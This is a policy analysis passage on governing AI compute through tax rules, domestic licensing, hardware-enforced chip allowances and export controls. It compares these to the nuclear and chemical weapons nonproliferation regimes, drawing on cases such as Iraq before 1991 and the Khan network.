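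The same bill would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centers that lacked a high rating for environmental design. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. On $1.1 billion of chips, a full deduction at the 21% corporate tax rate saves $231 million in the first year, compared with about $46 million under the ordinary five-year schedule. A company denied the benefit would still get the remaining tax savings in later years, so the bill would only delay them.

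A third bill would withdraw bonus depreciation from AI data centers for five years, whatever their design, and spend the added revenue on workers. According to the summary in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the bill's purpose "is not to slow innovation or discourage AI adoption."

| Law or bill | Applies to | Main duty | Advance permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
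| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify, manage risks, report incidents | No |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish plans, report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish plans, report incidents | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Most capable models | None; tests are voluntary | No |
| S.5061 (proposed) | Models with dangerous capabilities | Give NSA access, register | No |
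| S.5054 (proposed) | Data centers of 25 megawatts or more | Disclose energy and water use | No |

King & Spalding thought the Warner bills were unlikely to pass in their current form during the current Congress, but expected some of the issues to return in 2027.

China comes closer to requiring a license to release a model. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government if the service could influence public opinion. These checks focus on the model's output and don't limit compute.

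Domestic licensing could prevent accumulation, but no government listed here uses it for that purpose. One sound argument for border controls is that they already exist and have stopped shipments, while a license to own AI chips has only been proposed.

### Chips that need renewed permission

A government could also make its permission expire. Offline licensing does this by giving each chip an allowance of operations and a counter that tracks how many remain. When the counter reaches zero, the owner has to apply for another allowance. If the authority approves, it sends a cryptographically signed license, and the chip checks the signature before resuming normal work. The license can arrive on a physical device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

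Suppose each H100 gets an allowance of 10²¹ FLOP, which lasts about 29 days at 40% utilization. If the authority refuses to renew, a cluster of 32,500 chips can perform at most another 3.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example. But a company with 100,000 chips could complete the whole run on a single set of allowances. The authority would therefore need to know how many chips each company used, or make the allowances much smaller.

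The counter also doesn't show what a chip is being used for. A refusal meant to stop a training run would also stop a chatbot running on the same chips, so a false alarm could be expensive.

#### Readiness

Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year. Intel has already used firmware to switch on features of its Xeon processors after sale. But they rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low.

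Building the check into the hardware would be more secure. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 security blocks across the chip, and each block checks the license separately. At fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. This design is easier to protect but might slow the chip down.

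The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a full hardware system, which would need another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues expect the same research to take two to five years for a system that could resist a state working in secret, and they knew of no significant progress by late 2025.

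#### Weaknesses

Someone might forge a license, steal the authority's signing key or interfere with the counter. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. That standard is sensible for a data center in Texas but much less useful for a smuggled chip, because no inspector will see the chip.

The millions of chips already in use don't have such a system. Scher and colleagues are hopeful that owners could add one to existing chips within a year or two once a design exists, but someone would first have to locate the chips. Foreign buyers might also refuse chips that another government could shut down, which would give Chinese chipmakers a new selling point.

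Offline licensing does not fit neatly into either border controls or internal governance. An American authority could renew or stop renewing the allowance of a chip in Malaysia, so it would keep the control that an ordinary exporter loses at delivery.

### Objections to domestic licensing

#### It doesn't bind foreign laboratories

If the United States alone stopped its laboratories, Chinese companies could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

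A government that fears both foreign and American laboratories needs export controls as well as domestic licenses. A domestic license could also cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, a case the November 2026 export rule does not cover.

#### The government may want the build-up

A domestic licensing office might approve nearly every data center, because officials may want the investment, the jobs and the lead over China. American tax law currently helps companies build AI data centers, and even Warner's package aims to keep the United States ahead in AI.

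Governments sometimes restrain industries they want to succeed. The US Food and Drug Administration refuses to approve some new drugs, although the US government values the pharmaceutical industry. But refusing a drug rarely looks like giving a rival country a military advantage, as limiting domestic AI compute might, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

Scher and colleagues address the conflict of interest by giving Chinese inspectors a veto over American training runs and American inspectors a veto over Chinese runs, so that neither country could quietly approve its own laboratories' runs. But both governments would have to give up the race before this safeguard existed. A purely American license has no such safeguard, and the government's incentive to approve is the most serious problem with using one in case D.

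#### Government projects may be exempt

A government can exempt its own projects from the law. S.5061 would apply when a company introduced a model into interstate or foreign commerce, so it might never apply to a model that an intelligence agency trained for its own use. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes.

A license to own chips could still cover private suppliers, such as a cloud company that rents its data center to an army. The MIRI draft also binds governments. Its inspectors could visit suspicious sites, and whistleblowers could report hidden ones. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation might not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermined it.

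#### Licensing may protect established companies

A company with hundreds of lawyers can handle a licensing process more easily than a start-up. The industry is already concentrated. Leading AI companies have proposed an industry body to oversee safety standards, modeled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and King & Spalding report that the Treasury Secretary has discussed the idea with the companies.

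How much licensing protects these companies depends on its requirements. If it requires expensive safety reports but allows clusters of any size, it mainly burdens newcomers. A firm limit on cluster size would affect SpaceX, Amazon and Microsoft first, and might never affect a start-up with 1,000 chips. Companies that support licensing may prefer it without such a limit.

#### The threshold may be wrong

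*The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes American policy for defining advanced AI by chips and training compute instead of by what the systems do in practice. A license based on compute would have the same fault. It could delay a harmless weather model and miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train.

Experts disagree on whether to raise or lower the existing thresholds. Ansari cites advice that the EU should raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because more and more models pass it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, used more than that, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

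Scher and colleagues defend a low limit because a limit that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. A regulator can raise the limit next month, but it can't recall a dangerous model once someone has copied it. But at $5 per chip-hour, delaying a harmless run on 32,500 H100s wastes about $3.9 million a day, and society also loses the benefits the model would have provided.

Their wider plan would give governments the power to monitor computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse this power, but they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave a superintelligent system in the hands of a few people.

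### What domestic licensing does in the five cases

A state with no advanced chip factory (case A) won't refuse itself a license, but foreign licensing could still affect it. American licensing could keep it from renting a cluster in Virginia, and production quotas would make chips scarcer and more expensive. Offline licensing might also shut down chips it had smuggled in, but its engineers could try to defeat the mechanism, and no inspectors would be there to find evidence of tampering.

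China (case B) could limit its own laboratories as effectively as the United States could limit American ones. It already reviews AI services before they reach the public, so it has officials who could enforce such a limit. Outsiders would have little reason to trust the limit without inspections like those in the MIRI draft.

If a Chinese developer rents compute in Malaysia (case C), Malaysia would issue the relevant license. It could refuse to let a data center be built or limit each customer's use of it. Since Malaysia depends heavily on data centers for investment, it would probably do either only under American pressure.

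Domestic licensing has its clearest advantage in the case of an American laboratory (case D). A license to own chips, combined with a limit on rented compute, could stop the laboratory's next cluster before the chips arrived. A license to train could limit what the laboratory did with the chips it already had. Export controls and identity checks don't do either of these things.

The small group with 100 H100s (case E) is below every threshold in current law. It is above the MIRI draft's limit of 16, so its chips would have to be in a monitored building. Its 90-day run of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become difficult to find at about 100 chips, so the group might not register them.

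## What nuclear and chemical controls show

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe the controls on nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for a binding limit on compute. Both regimes restrict exports, but they also send inspectors to sites inside member countries, so neither is an example of export controls preventing accumulation on their own.

### How nuclear controls work

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most modern plants use gas centrifuges, metal cylinders that spin at about the speed of sound. Plutonium forms inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel.

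The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-armed countries. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. As the Carnegie Endowment (2013) explains, Article III.2 forbids members to supply nuclear items to countries without nuclear weapons unless the items are covered by safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These exports are therefore allowed only if the buyer accepts controls inside its own territory.

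The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary body of 48 governments, agrees on common export rules, but each government decides on licenses under its own law. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a member that refuses an export tells the others so they can refuse the same buyer.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* contain two lists. The "trigger list" covers items designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and exporting them triggers safeguards. The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as machine tools and lasers. The rules are strictest for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under the version published by the IAEA (2011), suppliers should refuse it to any country that has not reported to the United Nations that it has effective export controls.

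The IAEA's accounting works like a bank reconciliation:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 512, 8 kilograms are missing, an amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 0.1% could hide the same loss. The agency therefore also uses cameras, motion detectors and samples from the surroundings that can contain traces of undeclared work.

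Governments also license nuclear material at home. An American company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to possess enriched uranium, even if the uranium never crosses a border. No comparable license exists for AI chips.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. The inspectors checked declared material while Iraqi engineers worked on enrichment at undeclared sites. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) recounts that between 1981 and 1991 the engineers tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before settling on electromagnetic separation. The program cost many billions of dollars and did not produce a bomb.

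Export controls missed much of the program because the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had no dual-use list. According to the NSG's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, the program bought uncontrolled industrial goods and used them to build items on the trigger list.

The United States did require licenses for many dual-use goods, but it granted them. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyzed Commerce Department records and found that the department issued 771 licenses for more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq from 1985 to 1990. The report also found that the department issued some of them without consulting the Defense, State or Energy Departments, although federal rules required it to. Only about $500 million of the goods reached Iraq, because some contracts fell through and sanctions followed the invasion of Kuwait.

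Officials did catch some purchases. In July 1990, the White House blocked the sale of a furnace for melting high-performance metals. The buyer had claimed it was for making artificial limbs, but American intelligence learned that Iraq wanted it for military purposes, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports*. About two weeks earlier, the United States and its allies had stopped requiring a license to sell such furnaces to developing countries.

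Inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's program only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. Border controls and inspections had both failed, and governments strengthened both. The suppliers adopted the dual-use list in 1992, and the IAEA later gained wider access to undeclared sites in countries that agreed to it. Britain also had a rule for exporters that was close to KYC. They had to take all reasonable steps to check that their goods were not for chemical or biological weapons, and in 1991 Britain extended this duty to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1992).

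### The Khan network

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of India's 1974 test of a nuclear device made with Canadian and American technology, including a Canadian reactor that had no safeguards. After the test, the United States invited six other supplier countries to agree on stricter rules.

In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) uses British government archives to argue that the Nuclear Suppliers Group remained incomplete until the 1990s. France refused to make exports conditional on safeguards at every one of a buyer's nuclear sites. The members could not resolve the dispute, so they did not meet from 1978 to 1991 and made no progress on dual-use goods.

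Pakistan benefited from this gap. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor on the project, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in 1975. The United States had foreseen a problem of this kind and in 1960 had asked its European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive.

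Stewart found that Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods. With no working suppliers' group, governments took several years to coordinate controls on particular items. Under American pressure, France gave up its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, which blocked one route to a bomb. But from 1981 to 1986 China supplied Pakistan with highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. According to Kroenig, Pakistan had assembled a bomb by 1990.

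Khan's network then sold enrichment equipment or designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Systematic efforts to intercept weapons shipments began only in May 2003 (Pollack 2011). That October, officials diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory, and Libya gave up its program two months later. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so it had no duty to open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. Its government did not stop Khan's exports, and his network could also move production to countries with weaker rules. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that supply controls do not account for how smugglers adapt, so officials are left reacting to each new method.

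UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every UN member. States must outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private actors. They must also account for dangerous materials, guard them, police their borders and control exports, including checks on the final user. The resolution lists border and export controls among the "domestic controls" that each country needs, so it treats them as part of internal governance rather than an alternative to it.

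### Did withholding technology stop the bomb?

Political scientists disagree about how much supply controls have achieved. Kroenig tested whether foreign help made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, which meant help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He did not count ordinary power reactors.

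Twelve countries received such help. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received help. Kroenig used a statistical model that estimates how much each factor multiplies a country's risk of acquiring the bomb at any given time. The coefficient for sensitive assistance was 2.093, which gives:

e^2.093 ≈ 8.1 times the risk

Countries that want a bomb may look harder for help, which would make the help seem more effective than it is. Kroenig therefore repeated the analysis for the 18 countries that had weapons programs.

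| Factor | Risk multiplied by, all countries | Risk multiplied by, countries with weapons programs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Industrial capacity above a threshold | 31 | 26 |
| One point more democratic on a 20-point scale | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These estimates are very uncertain. The standard error for sensitive assistance implies a 95% range of about 2 to 28 times the risk across all countries, and the full model uses nine variables to explain at most nine acquisitions. But the result held when Kroenig removed variables one at a time and compared recipients with similar countries that received no help.

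Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is much more skeptical of technology controls. Kemp studied the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies, and concluded that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. In the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts 13 that did so without outside help.

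Kemp argues that the required technology has stayed the same while countries' industries have improved. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research program is still difficult. Libya seems to have failed at this because of its own political and bureaucratic problems, and Iraq may have too.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In Kroenig's model, industrial capacity matters even more than foreign help, which fits Kemp's argument that industrialized countries can manage without it. Kroenig also counts countries with bombs, while Kemp counts countries with centrifuges, including some, such as Italy and Sweden, that never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most states that could build one have decided that good relations with other countries are worth more.

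Neither study supports abandoning export controls. Kemp thinks they still hinder states that want high-performance centrifuges or other routes to a bomb. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1994) had similarly concluded that the controls can't completely block weapons programs, but make them more expensive and allow time for other measures.

Kroenig's list of suppliers is evidence against premise 3, that exporting governments are willing to refuse. The nuclear help came from the Soviet Union, France, China, Italy, Germany and Pakistan. Governments often gave it cheaply or for nothing because they wanted to strengthen the recipient. The Soviet Union, for example, helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Better customs checks would not have stopped transfers that the exporting government wanted.

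Some researchers think that supplying technology can also restrain a country. *Supply to Deny* argues that studies of the dangers of nuclear assistance have overshadowed its benefits for nonproliferation. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that a civilian nuclear program makes a weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging to the country. The United States relies on similar leverage over Malaysian data centers.

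### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The ingredients of chemical weapons are a closer match for AI chips in one respect, because industry also uses many of them in large quantities. Thiodiglycol is used to make inks and dyes, and is also one step away from mustard gas. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 members to make, keep or transfer chemical weapons. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules, each with rules for both trade and domestic industry.

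| Schedule | Example | Exports | At home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin | Only to members, for research, medicine or protection | At most one tonne per country; inspections |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Only to members | Declare sites above 1 tonne a year; inspections above 10 |
| 3 | Phosgene | Non-members must certify the use | Declare sites above 30 tonnes a year; inspections above 200 |

The thresholds in the table apply to the chemicals named, and a few other Schedule 2 chemicals have lower ones. Members declare their sites every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can take samples. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise "challenge inspection", but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

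Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed virtually all the stockpiles they declared, under OPCW verification. Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

The largest chemical weapons stockpiles belonged to Russia and the United States. Export controls could not have removed them, because the weapons were already inside those countries. This makes the chemical regime a better precedent than the nuclear one for someone who fears AI systems regardless of who builds them. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons for now, and the suppliers' rules of the 1970s covered only exports to countries without them. Stewart explains that this protected the interests of the nuclear powers. American chip controls have a similar gap, since they do not restrict American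 laboratories (case D).

Border controls can also miss small groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought ingredients for sarin in Japan through front companies and made the sarin there for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, so customs officers had no weapon to intercept.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track AI chips much as they track fissile material, and to verify that owners scrap obsolete ones. Counting chips should be easier than measuring plutonium, since each chip is a separate object and a registry could record its serial number. A large data center is also easier to find than a small centrifuge plant, which Kemp considers enormously difficult to detect.

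The problem is the number of chips. The 32,500 H100s in the example are 0.2% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. An inspector who knew the location of 99.8% of the world's compute could still miss enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

Commercial pressure is also much stronger for AI chips than for nuclear equipment. Nuclear equipment has few buyers, yet rivalry between exporters still complicated the talks of the 1970s. French officials wanted common rules partly to stop suppliers from gaining a commercial advantage. Nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell enrichment plants without shutting down a large industry. The AI chip business is far bigger, and most buyers have ordinary uses for the chips, so exporters have to distinguish dangerous customers from thousands of legitimate ones.

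Chips become outdated faster than nuclear material. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stolen stock remains usable in a bomb for as long as anyone keeps it. A country that can't buy new chips soon falls behind the rest of the world, which gives the exporter more leverage. But old chips can still be dangerous, because better algorithms let them do more.

The strongest point in favor of chip controls is that nearly all leading AI chips depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Kemp's argument depends on the basic centrifuge being old and simple, and these chips are neither. A state with no advanced chip factory (case A) is much further from making its own chips than most states are from making a centrifuge.

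China (case B) is closer to the countries that Kemp studied. Controls can keep it from making the best chips while leaving it able to make adequate ones, just as they hinder high-performance centrifuges more than basic ones. Having fewer suppliers also makes each one's cooperation more important. France alone blocked full safeguards in the 1970s, and Taiwan or the Netherlands could do similar damage to chip controls.

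The nuclear comparison fails for rented compute. A bomb-maker must physically possess uranium, but a Chinese developer can train a model on chips in Malaysia (case C), so counting chips doesn't reveal the developer's accumulation of compute the way weighing uranium might reveal a stockpile. However, a compute provider can cut off the developer's access, which a uranium supplier can't do after delivery.

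### What chip controls can borrow

The most useful idea in the nuclear regime is to supply technology in return for inspections. Exporters could apply it to chips by selling only to countries whose data centers identify their customers, report large clusters and admit inspectors. The November 2026 rule imposes some of these conditions, but the United States wrote it alone. Under the NPT, countries agreed to the inspections, an international agency carries them out, and members gain access to civilian technology. Malaysia might accept inspectors from such an agency more readily than from a country whose companies compete with its own.

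Chip exporters can also learn from the nuclear suppliers' delay in controlling dual-use goods. The suppliers published their trigger list in 1978 but did not add a dual-use list until 1992, after Iraq had spent years buying parts and tools. For chips, the equivalent goods are manufacturing machines, their spare parts and high-bandwidth memory, some of which are already controlled. A new supplier outside the group could still make such controls much less effective, as China did when it helped Pakistan. The existing forum for dual-use controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members and decides by consensus, but China is not a member and no inspectors check compliance.
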